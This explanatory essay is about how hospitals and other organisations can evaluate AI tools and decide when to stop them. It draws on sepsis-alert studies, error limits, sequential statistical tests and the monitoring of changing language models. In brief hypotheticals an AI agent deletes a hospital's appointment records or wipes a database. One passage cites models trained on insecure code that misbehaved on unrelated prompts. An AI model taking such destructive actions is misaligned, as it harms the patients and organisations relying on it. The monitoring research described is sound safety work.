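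How researchers count predictions matters even more. Most studies give each patient one score, the highest before sepsis began. Using this method on 31,951 hospital stays, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the new version. When they counted every prediction separately, it fell to 0.62. The lower figure is closer to the situation of a nurse who has to decide what to do on seeing one score, because the higher one measures how well the model picks out patients over a whole stay.

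The redesign has therefore fixed much of the original failure, but false alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. They also found that the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very poor results from a model that worked well there, and the fault would lie in how the hospital had set up the tool.

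### Accurate alerts and useful alerts

An alert helps a patient only if the model raises it, staff don't already know about the problem, and they act on it. The Michigan figures give a rough upper limit on what better use of the first version could have achieved there. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those it flagged had not received timely antibiotics. Even if doctors had responded perfectly to every alert, at most those 183, or 7 per cent of all patients with sepsis, would have received antibiotics sooner. Staff would have dealt with about 38 alerts for each of these patients. Alerts might have helped in other ways, such as closer monitoring, but more staff training could not have raised that limit.

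Yet the first version seems to have helped patients elsewhere. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland. The system generated alerts for all the patients it classified as at risk, but staff saw them only for a randomly chosen group. According to ContagionLive, 285 patients had visible alerts and 313 received standard care. Patients with visible alerts got antibiotics significantly faster, and Case Western Reserve University reports that they also had more days alive and out of hospital.

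MetroHealth sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Epic's nursing director credits the result to people and process as well as technology (Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The trial compared the whole arrangement with ordinary care, so it can't show how much the pharmacists contributed. The model may also have been more accurate at MetroHealth, which later had the lowest sepsis rate of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

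Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports a retrospective analysis of another group of emergency patients, in which Epic's model made no difference to how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the same software can be useful in one workflow and make no difference in another.

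### Users can misjudge the benefit

People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, so asking them is a cheaper but fallible way to assess it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared programmers' estimates with their measured working times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

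A manager relying on a staff survey would have recorded a success. A survey could also make a useful tool look like a failure, because people may resent a tool even when it saves them time.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but the margins of error for both groups included zero. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because some programmers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

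The 19 per cent slowdown is therefore a finding about tools from early 2025. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but could not give a reliable figure. The follow-up also shows why an organisation should run such a trial before its staff refuse to work without the tool.

### What people blame

Organisations often explain a failed deployment by listing what went wrong, with items such as poor training or unclear responsibility. Rieskamp, Budnik and Mirbabaie (2025), in *Why AI Deployment Fails in Organisations*, tried to get behind such lists. They reviewed 91 studies of the social and behavioural problems that accompany AI and sorted the problems under seven conditions, taken from a 1977 theory of why information systems fail:

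- Designers make unexamined assumptions about users.
- Nobody has clear responsibility for what the system does.
- Designers improve one part of the work and ignore the effects on the rest.
- The organisation pursues efficiency and neglects social goals.
- Designers consult too few of the people affected.
- They assume that people and circumstances will stay the same.
- The organisation installs the tool without retraining staff or reorganising work.

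These are plausible causes, and the MetroHealth trial gives some reason to take the last one seriously. But the review can't show how much each contributes to failure. It left out purely technical papers, so it was bound to find mostly social causes. It also links biased output to five of the seven conditions, and excessive reliance on the tool to four.

The deeper difficulty is that the failed deployments are not compared with successful ones. If 80 per cent of failed projects had trained their staff badly, but so had 80 per cent of successful projects, bad training would not distinguish the two groups. People also tend to name causes they can see. A manager knows that staff missed a training session but has no way of knowing that the vendor's labels came from billing codes. Interviews with the vendor might produce a different list of causes for the same failure. Rieskamp and colleagues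 present their framework as a basis for empirical testing, and an organisation can use it to choose what to change in an experiment.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The most informative experiment combines a silent test with a randomised one. The organisation first runs the tool without showing its output to anyone, as in Massachusetts, and measures its accuracy. It then shows the output for a random half of cases and hides it for the rest, as at MetroHealth. Together, the two results help narrow down whether the fault lies in the model or in how people use it.

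| Accuracy in silence | Effect of showing the output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Better outcomes | The tool works in this setting |
| Good | No improvement | Staff ignore the output, cannot act on it or already know what it tells them |
| Poor | No improvement | The model is at fault, or its settings are |
| Poor | Better outcomes | The yardstick is wrong, or the tool helps in a way it does not measure |

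These are starting points for further checks. In the second row, for example, the hospital can check whether treatment had already begun when the alerts appeared. In the third, it can have experts review a sample of the supposed errors before blaming the vendor. These checks don't require access to the model's weights, so a buyer can often make progress on the first step of the argument from an unknown cause, the claim that nobody can find the cause when an AI system fails. The buyer may learn whether wrong answers are the problem, though not why the model gives them.

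Running an older version on the same cases shows whether an update made things better or worse. This works only while the old version is still available. A hospital that rents a language model may lose access to old versions when the vendor retires them, but it can keep a fixed set of cases with carefully checked answers and test the current model on them every month. If the score drops and the hospital has changed nothing on its side, the vendor's system is the most likely cause. The hospital should repeat the test a few times before concluding this, because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

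Comparing outcomes before and after a tool arrives gives much weaker evidence. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study that found 44 per cent lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis after the introduction of alerts based on Epic's model. They warn that the study identified patients by billing codes and that staff may have begun to notice milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 known sepsis patients die in the year before the alerts. The next year, 20 patients die again, but doctors also diagnose 50 mild cases that they would previously have missed, and those patients all recover, as they would have without the alerts. The death rate falls from 20 to 13 per cent, even though the alerts saved nobody.

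A staggered introduction deals with part of this problem. The hospital starts using the tool on one ward after another, in random order, and compares the wards that have it with those still waiting. Suppose ward A starts in March, and its average time to antibiotics falls from 180 to 150 minutes. Over the same period, ward B, which is still waiting, improves from 180 to 165 minutes, perhaps because of a hospital-wide campaign about sepsis. The estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes:

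(150 − 180) − (165 − 180) = −15 minutes

A before-and-after comparison on ward A alone would have made the tool's effect look twice as large. Comparing the two wards assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is more believable with ten wards than with two. The hospital also has to define sepsis in a way that the alerts cannot influence, or the extra mild cases will distort this result too.

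The same method can test how staff use the tool. If every ward already has the alerts, the hospital can add pharmacists to the response one ward at a time while keeping the model the same. If each ward improves after its pharmacists join, the improvement probably comes from the new way of working.

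## Can an error limit set in advance decide when to stop?

A hospital can count the urgent messages its assistant misses without knowing why it misses them. Before deployment, the hospital could decide how many misses it will accept and commit to stopping if there are more. Such a rule is an *error limit*, a stopping criterion stated as a rate or number of failures. It is the most direct answer to the argument from an unknown cause, because the hospital could then decide to stop based on evidence of harm, without having to explain the harm.

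### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable, pointing out that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works.

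London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers stopped one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer, and dying more often, than those who did not. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy, and that hospitals should use AI only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and should keep checking it.

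London's argument is mainly about when to trust a system, but it also applies to stopping. If good results can justify using a system nobody understands, bad results can justify giving it up. But an unexplained failure, unlike an unexplained success, might have an easy fix, and a hospital that stops using the system may never find it. If the hospital keeps using the system while it looks for a fix, patients bear the risk.

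### How clinical trials stop for harm

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee of experts independent of the company or institution running the trial. The committee sees the results as they accumulate, including which patients received the new treatment, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, advises setting out the committee's questions and procedures in a written charter, ideally before the first patient joins. It also says that stopping a trial for harm usually requires less proof than stopping it because the treatment works.

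Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) shows how quickly a trial can be stopped. Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, on 15,067 patients. One group took it with an established drug, and the other took the established drug alone. At its monthly review on 1 December 2006, the committee monitoring the trial saw 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other. The next day, Pfizer announced it was ending the whole programme and said it would investigate whether related drugs carried the same risk. When the full results came out in 2007, the mechanism behind the extra deaths was still unknown.

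Pfizer therefore abandoned torcetrapib permanently without knowing how it killed people or whether a modified version would be safe. It did know that the drug caused the extra deaths, because the trial had assigned patients at random and more of those who took the drug died. A failure count alone provides less information about the cause. If the hospital's assistant misses too many messages, the count doesn't show whether the model, the prompt or the way patients write is responsible.

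Trials differ in how much the decision to stop depends on a number. The protocol of *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of emergency treatments for a dangerous heart rhythm, includes one analysis after 450 patients. Its criterion for harm is a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 2,000 trials. The torcetrapib deaths would not have met that criterion, because chance would produce a split at least that bad about once in 200 trials, assuming the two groups were the same size.

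By contrast, the protocol of *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a British trial of drugs to prevent blood clots, sets no statistical criterion for stopping for safety. The trial's committee may recommend stopping at any time if it judges that the treatment is causing avoidable harm. The FDA expects committees to weigh benefits against harms, and the sponsor makes the final decision. Medical practice therefore gives clearer support for stopping without an explanation than for stopping by a fixed rule.

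### A limit for the message-sorting assistant

Suppose the hospital has a nurse read a random sample of the messages the assistant sorted as routine. A message that turns out to be urgent is a miss. The hospital decides that a miss rate of 1 per cent among messages sorted as routine is acceptable and 3 per cent is not.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that suits this problem. The nurse keeps a running score and checks it after every message. The score measures how much better the results so far fit the unacceptable rate than the acceptable one. With n messages read and k misses among them, it is

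S = k × ln(0.03 / 0.01) + (n − k) × ln(0.97 / 0.99)

Each miss adds 1.099 and each correctly sorted message subtracts 0.0204, so it takes about 54 correct messages to cancel one miss.

The hospital also chooses how often it is willing to be wrong. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of stopping an assistant whose true rate is 1 per cent (a false alarm) and a 10 per cent chance of passing one whose true rate is 3 per cent (a missed alarm). These choices fix the two limits:

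- Stop if S rises above ln(0.90 / 0.05) = 2.89.
- Accept the assistant if S falls below ln(0.10 / 0.95) = −2.25.

The nurse keeps reading while the score is between the limits. Four misses in the first 100 messages give a score of 2.44, so the nurse keeps reading, provided the score did not cross the upper limit earlier. Five misses give a score of 3.55, and the hospital stops the deployment. An assistant with no misses passes after 111 messages.

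The test takes roughly 200 messages on average if the true rate is either 1 or 3 per cent. A nurse who reads 20 a day would finish in about two weeks. A test with the same error rates but a fixed number of messages needs almost 400. If the true rate is 2 per cent, Wald's test is about equally likely to reach either conclusion, which is reasonable for a hospital that has not said whether 2 per cent is acceptable.

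The calculation does not use the assistant's weights or the reason for any miss. For example, Basu and colleagues combined several tools into one scheme, and about 4 per cent of the messages it did not flag contained hazards. At that rate, the scheme would almost certainly fail this test, whether or not anybody could explain its misses.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A hospital might instead run an ordinary significance test every week and stop the first time the result is "significant at 5 per cent". But 5 per cent is the chance of a false alarm from one test on a sample whose size the hospital fixed beforehand. Each further test raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

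In 1969, the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues published the standard figures for how often a researcher who tests after each new pair of observations will find a difference that does not exist. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces them.

| Number of checks | False alarms, measurements on a scale | False alarms, yes-or-no outcomes |
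|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Ten unrelated tests would give at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time. The figure here is lower because each check reuses the data from earlier checks. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), with 100 checks on groups that grew to 1,000 people, gave a false-alarm rate of 37.6 per cent. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on testing changes to websites, notes that the rate reaches 100 per cent if testing can go on indefinitely.

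Wald's test avoids the problem because its limits account for a check after every message. Newer "anytime-valid" methods let people stop whenever they like. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) contrasts them with Wald's test, which fixes the stopping rule in advance.

A bet shows why they work. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the hospital's assistant is bad. Each miss triples the gambler's money, and each correct message reduces it by about 2 per cent. If the true miss rate is 1 per cent, the bet is exactly fair:

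0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.9798 = 1

Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of turning £1 into £20, however long they play. The hospital can therefore stop when the gambler reaches £20, and its risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5 per cent even if it checks every day for years. Five misses in 100 messages would bring the gambler about £35. On Wald's scale, £20 is a score of 3.00, slightly above the earlier limit of 2.89.

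The guarantee can make a method slow to react. In the simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the anytime-valid methods raised false alarms only about 2 per cent of the time, although the rule allowed 5 per cent, which suggests they were stricter than necessary.

### Limits chosen after the results

In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because more patients seemed to be dying. Newspapers reported that 80 per cent of the last ten patients had died. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme, using a death rate of 15 per cent as the benchmark. The death rate within 30 days was 21 per cent overall (79 patients) and 50 per cent among the last ten.

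At the end of the series, three of the tests, including Wald's, found too many deaths and four did not. If each test had been in use from the start, one would have raised the alarm at the 16th operation, Wald's at the 56th, and two others only at the 230th. Their chances of a false alarm somewhere in the series ranged from 0.2 to 28 per cent. Poloniecki and colleagues conclude that when people choose a test after seeing poor results, nobody can calculate how likely a false alarm was. A hospital that chooses its limit in advance avoids this problem and the suspicion that it picked the test that gave the answer it wanted.

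Keeping to the limit is harder. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested language models on 142 questions about current Australian rules for clinicians, such as which medicines the state subsidises. Before running any model, Epstein wrote down a rule that models would fail if the best model's whole margin of error was below 90 per cent accuracy and pass if it was all above. Otherwise, the test needed more questions. In September, after getting the results, Epstein raised the threshold to 95 per cent, arguing that one error in ten was too many for such decisions.

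The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7 per cent, with a margin of error from 87.1 to 96.0, so the result is undecided under either threshold. With the same score on about 500 questions, the model would have passed under the original threshold and failed under the new one. The reason for the change was sensible, and Epstein disclosed it and described 95 per cent as a personal judgement. But a hospital could also find a sensible reason to lower its threshold.

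### Failures too rare to count

Ruling out rare failures takes many cases, even when none of them fails. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is 0.999 to the power n, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 cases. The hospital therefore needs about that many cases without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. For a rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. The nurse who reads 20 messages a day would need 150 working days to read 3,000 messages and 1,500 to read 30,000.

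An assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 messages has a 37 per cent chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a failure. If each failure could cost a life, the hospital may not learn that the rate is too high until several people have died.

For some rare failures, the limit can be set at zero, so that a single case stops the deployment. The FDA notes that experts can sometimes tell from a single event that a drug was responsible, and gives Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, as an example. By contrast, many heart attacks among elderly patients would happen without the drug, so only a comparison of rates can implicate it. An AI agent deleting a hospital's appointment records is like the skin reaction, because the log shows what the agent did and no comparison of rates is needed. But a limit of zero takes effect only after the first disaster, so it cannot replace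 protections that prevent one.

### Agreeing on what a failure is

An error limit presupposes that people agree on what to count. Physicians can disagree about which messages are urgent, and hospitals often dispute the yardstick itself. Small disagreements matter when the limit is low. Suppose the assistant's true miss rate is 1 per cent, but the nurse who checks the pile wrongly calls 2 per cent of the routine messages urgent. The apparent rate is then

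0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298

An acceptable assistant appears to have just reached the unacceptable rate of 3 per cent. The hospital can reduce this error by having a doctor check each apparent miss, which is manageable because there are few.

People may disagree about the answer even to a factual question. Epstein chose questions with one verifiable answer but still had to correct one of the answers, on acute rheumatic fever, because it did not match the current guideline. One general practitioner wrote all the answers, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently.

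The wrong definition can also hide a danger. London discusses a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and ranked patients with asthma as low-risk. The ranking was accurate because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. An error limit on the predictions would therefore never have stopped the model, yet a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have sent people with asthma home. Examining what the model had learned revealed this problem, which counting its errors could not have done. London argues that hospitals should test a model on the exact decision they want it to support. Such a test would probably have exposed the problem too, but it might have harmed some patients.

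### Seeing failures in time

The nurse's sample works because anyone qualified can judge a message on the day it arrives, but many failures take longer to appear. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that the correct answers needed to measure a medical system's performance are often late, expensive or unavailable. If the assistant sorts 100 messages a day and the hospital can recognise a miss only from the patient's outcome over the next 30 days, the assistant will sort another 3,000 messages before the hospital can count the miss that crosses the limit.

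When outcomes arrive late, one response is to watch for changes that are visible at once, such as a shift in the kind of patient who writes. Such a shift is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that the assistant is making more mistakes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with these substitutes for outcomes, recommends basing continuous monitoring on sequential statistics, but its own evaluation uses simple thresholds.

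Wald's test also depends on how people find the failures. If nurses read only the messages that worry them, they will find more misses than a random sample would contain, and the test will raise the alarm too soon. Safety testers also search selectively, using each result to choose the next question. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that nobody had previously worked out valid sequential tests for such searches. Complaints can also undercount failures, because patients whose urgent message goes unanswered may never learn that a machine sorted it.

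Sequential methods have made more progress with agents, whose steps another program can score immediately. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 method that compares an agent's scores so far with those of past successes and failures. If the false-alarm rate is set at 5 per cent, it raises the alarm when the scores are 20 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. This applies the gambler's rule to one task instead of a whole deployment. The method needs labelled past runs that resemble the present one, and the scoring program may be wrong.

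### Comparing with the alternative

In the torcetrapib trial, 82 deaths among some 7,500 people at high risk of heart disease would not have looked remarkable without the comparison group, which had 51. Most AI deployments have no comparison group. If 4 per cent of the messages that nurses sort into the routine pile are urgent, a hospital that stops its assistant at 3 per cent and goes back to sorting by hand makes its patients less safe.

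A fixed limit therefore depends on a judgement about how well the alternative performs, and the figures behind that judgement may be poor. Poloniecki and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to establish the national death rate for heart transplants. They used 15 per cent, but other sources gave figures between 9 and 12.3 per cent. The hospital can get better figures by having nurses sort a random share of messages without the assistant and applying the same check to both sets. The difference between the two miss rates matters more for the decision than either rate alone. The comparison also guards against blaming the assistant for a rise in misses during, say, a flu outbreak, when more messages are urgent and both rates go up.

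### Counting failures of a system that changes

Unlike aspirin, which is the same substance in every packet, a rented language model may change from one month to the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 connections to models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The suspected changes can't be confirmed without the providers' records, and a change in a model's output probabilities need not make it worse at sorting messages.

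The deployment can also change while the model stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifting prompts, new users and changes in the documents a system retrieves among the reasons to monitor continuously. Its approach is to look for the moment when results begin to differ from an agreed baseline.

Without such a method, a long good record can conceal a decline. Suppose the assistant's miss rate is 1 per cent for 1,000 messages and then rises to 3 per cent. If the nurse never restarts the score, it will be about −9.2 when the rate changes and will take more than 900 further messages to reach 3.00. The usual remedy, a cusum chart, resets the score to zero whenever it drops below zero, so the alarm comes about 200 messages after the change. But the hospital has to accept an occasional false alarm, because a chart that runs for ever will eventually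 raise one. The limits that Poloniecki and colleagues used for their cusum chart would produce one about every 3,662 operations.

Hospitals can also check for a new model directly. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model a fixed set of questions and adds up the evidence of change by an anytime-valid method. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses questions on which a model is almost undecided between two next words, so that even a tiny change in the model changes the answer. This approach worked on 131 connections at about a thirtieth of the cost of the alternatives. Neither method needs access to the weights. If a hospital detects a change, its old count may no longer describe the system it is using, and it should start a new one.

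### Where a limit can settle the matter

An error limit settles whether to stop when the failures are fairly common, a qualified person can recognise them quickly, and the hospital can compare them with how it works without AI. Urgent messages misfiled as routine meet these conditions if nurses read a random sample. So do wrong refunds by a customer-service agent, if somebody checks a sample against the refund policy. In such cases, about 200 checks can show whether the failure rate is tolerable, and there is enough time to make them if the model changes only every few months. A limit of zero also settles the question for a serious and obvious failure, such as an agent wiping a database.

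A limit is much less useful when the failure is a vague decline in quality, like the one users reported in OpenAI's Codex, because people can't agree on what to count. It also fails for rare harms that look like ordinary bad luck, such as a slightly higher death rate among patients whose doctors follow an AI system's advice. A randomised comparison might reveal the harm, but it would need thousands of patients.

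When a limit works, it is a counterexample to the third step of the argument from an unknown cause, which is that the decision always depends on whether the failure can be repaired. The hospital can stop at five misses in 100 because patients are at risk now, even if a repair might be possible next month. A defender of the argument can still say that the limit justifies only a pause. Pfizer's decision on torcetrapib shows that a bad enough result can end a programme permanently, but an AI system's prompt can be changed and the system tried again the following week, which was not possible with the drug.

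## What does knowing the cause change once a system has failed?

Suppose the nurse finds five misses in the first 100 messages, and the hospital switches its assistant off, as its error limit requires. The hospital then has to decide how much of the assistant to keep off, whether to repair or abandon it, when to restart it, and which earlier test results still count.

Engineers may find an out-of-date triage guideline among the documents the assistant retrieves and stop the misses by removing it, or they may search for two weeks and find nothing.

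| Choice | Outdated guideline found | No cause found |
|---|---|---|
| How much to switch off | Only the messages that the guideline covers | The whole assistant |
| Repair or abandon | Replace the guideline | A gamble on whether a repair exists |
| When to restart | After a test on the affected messages and a short check of the rest | After a complete new test |
| Which earlier results count | Those the guideline could not have influenced | All of them if nothing changes, perhaps none after a change |

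Knowing the cause matters most for deciding how much the hospital has to switch off. If the hospital doesn't know the cause, it has to guess which restrictions on the assistant will help. Even if all five missed messages concern mental health, for example, five are too few to show that messages on other subjects are safe. Letting the assistant sort only 5 per cent of the messages puts fewer patients at risk, but each of those patients runs the same risk as before.

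The hospital can decide when to restart without knowing the cause. During a pause, nurses sort every message by hand, so the hospital can test the assistant silently on the same messages. An assistant with no misses passes the hospital's test after 111 messages, which may take only a day or two if 100 arrive each day. But the hospital shouldn't keep testing an unchanged assistant until it passes, because one that misses 3 per cent passes one test in ten and has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven tries. After the assistant passes, the hospital can still restart in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, in which developers limit the risk early on while safe operation builds confidence.

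### When a diagnosis is worth its cost

The choice between repairing and abandoning the assistant is a decision under uncertainty. Suppose that continuing with a repair gains the hospital 400 points if the cause is repairable and loses 600 if it is not, because patients come to harm while the attempt goes on. Stopping is worth 0. If p is the chance that the cause is repairable, continuing is worth on average

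400p − 600(1 − p) = 1,000p − 600

This is zero when p is 60 per cent, so the hospital should continue if p is higher and stop if it is lower. To use this rule, the hospital has to estimate how likely a repair is, which it can do without knowing the cause, for instance from how often similar repairs have worked.

Now suppose the estimate is exactly 60 per cent, so that continuing and stopping are equally good. The hospital can order a diagnosis that is correct with probability a, whichever kind of cause is present. It will continue if the diagnosis is "repairable" and stop otherwise. The diagnosis is then worth

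0.6 × a × 400 − 0.4 × (1 − a) × 600 = 240(2a − 1)

A diagnosis that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth 24 points, one that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 144, and a perfect one is worth 240. If the staff time and delay of an investigation amount to a loss of 100 points, the hospital should investigate to get the 80 per cent diagnosis but not the 55 per cent one.

The same diagnosis can be useless if the hospital starts from a different estimate. If the initial estimate is 20 per cent, an 80 per cent accurate diagnosis of "repairable" raises it only to 50 per cent, so the hospital should stop whatever the result. If the initial estimate is 90 per cent, a diagnosis of "not repairable" lowers it only to 69 per cent, so the hospital should continue whatever the result. A diagnosis of this accuracy can change the decision only if the initial estimate is between about 27 and 86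 per cent. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proves more generally that when an agent's plan has gone wrong, measuring the damage is useful only if the result could change what the agent does.

The formula assumes that the diagnosis is equally accurate for both kinds of cause. In this example, a vendor who calls every fault repairable would be right 60 per cent of the time, but the advice would be worthless because the hospital would always continue. The diagnosis doesn't have to be detailed. Current methods often can't identify the faulty step in an agent's run, but the hospital only needs to know whether the fault is of a kind it can repair.

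Trying a repair can also help find the cause, because a failed repair is evidence about the fault. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) examines when automated systems should ask busy human experts for a diagnosis, and shows that it can be better to attempt a repair first and call the expert only if it fails. In a simulation built on 177 real software defects, selective use of expert diagnosis raised the share of jobs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points compared with automated repair alone. It also raised net value by 1.85 per cent, though that gain is uncertain. Trying first makes sense when a failed attempt uses only computing time, so a hospital should try repairs on saved messages before using them on patients.

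A plausible diagnosis can do harm if people treat it as certain. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) warns that a repair that works locally can cause another failure later. In its experiments, a controller that assigned half the probability to a repair proposed by a language model, and spread the other half over the alternatives, had lower costs than one that assigned all of it to the proposed repair.

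### What a change does to old test results

Results from before a change to the assistant may still be useful afterwards. How useful they are depends on how much of the assistant's behavior the change affects, which can be hard to predict.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this on a task similar to sorting messages. Language models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the prompt the same, replaced each model with a newer one, and counted the judgements that went from right to wrong. The accuracy figures below come from one of their two test collections, and the counts of these judgements come from both together.

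| Update | Accuracy before and after | Judgements spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |

The figures add up only if the last column gives shares of all judgements, including those the old model got wrong. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got about half of the old model's correct judgements wrong. The first three updates raised accuracy on this collection but also introduced errors on some cases that the previous model had judged correctly. A hospital that upgraded its model to fix one kind of miss could therefore introduce another, even if average accuracy improved.

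Yu and colleagues conclude that people need to recheck a prompt after every model update. Rechecking only the answers most likely to have gotten worse would take less work, but Sheng and Lu (2026) found no single warning sign that works for all tasks and updates (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*). Most of the signs they tested also require access to the model's internals, and a hospital that rents its model doesn't have that access.

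Retraining a model on a narrow task can have even wider effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming.

Some changes affect only one kind of message, and the hospital can check this. Suppose the serving software was cutting off long messages, and an engineer removes the limit. The hospital can run saved messages, including 1,000 short ones, through the old and new versions. If only long messages change labels, staff need to review only those, and the earlier results for short messages still count. The hospital can then be 95 per cent confident that the repair affects fewer than about 3 in 1,000 short messages. The check is harder when the model gives different answers to the same message from one run to the next.

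An assessor can give the old evidence partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's winter record should count in summer. In its example, even when the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The calculation assumes that the car itself stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

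An earlier study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), does consider a new version of the car. If an assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, every safe mile the old one drove also counts as evidence for the new one. If the assessor is 80 per cent confident, the new version needs so much further testing that, the study suggests, an assessor might ask why not start from scratch. Organisations rarely calculate this. In interviews for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), people who certify software said that vendors and evaluators negotiate the reuse of old evidence.

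Changing a system also weakens the evidence against it. After a repair, the vendor can argue that the five misses came from an assistant that no longer exists. That may be fair, but the thousands of correctly sorted messages came from the old assistant too. The hospital can't discard the failures and keep the successes as evidence unless it can show that the repair affected only the failures.

### Keeping the test, the evidence and the decision apart

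A disagreement about a failed system often mixes up what a test found, how far the finding can be trusted and what to do about it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that organisations record these separately. The test result contains the counts and margins of error. The assessment of the evidence classes each claim about the system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The deployment decision is one of five:

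- *Deploy*: run the system within stated boundaries.
- *Restrict*: run it only under explicit conditions, such as fewer uses or a shorter period.
- *Escalate*: pass the decision to somebody with more authority, and meanwhile do nothing that existing permissions do not cover.
- *Remediate*: fix a known deficiency and have somebody independent retest the system before extending its use.
- *Stop*: withdraw the system, either temporarily or permanently.

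Under these rules, an organisation may not deploy a system while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. Suppose the hospital claims that the assistant's miss rate is at most 3 per cent. Five misses in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 1.6 to 11.3 per cent, so the assistant may be acceptable. But the claim is unresolved, so the hospital may not resume normal use. It doesn't need to prove that the assistant is bad, or explain why it failed, to reach that decision.

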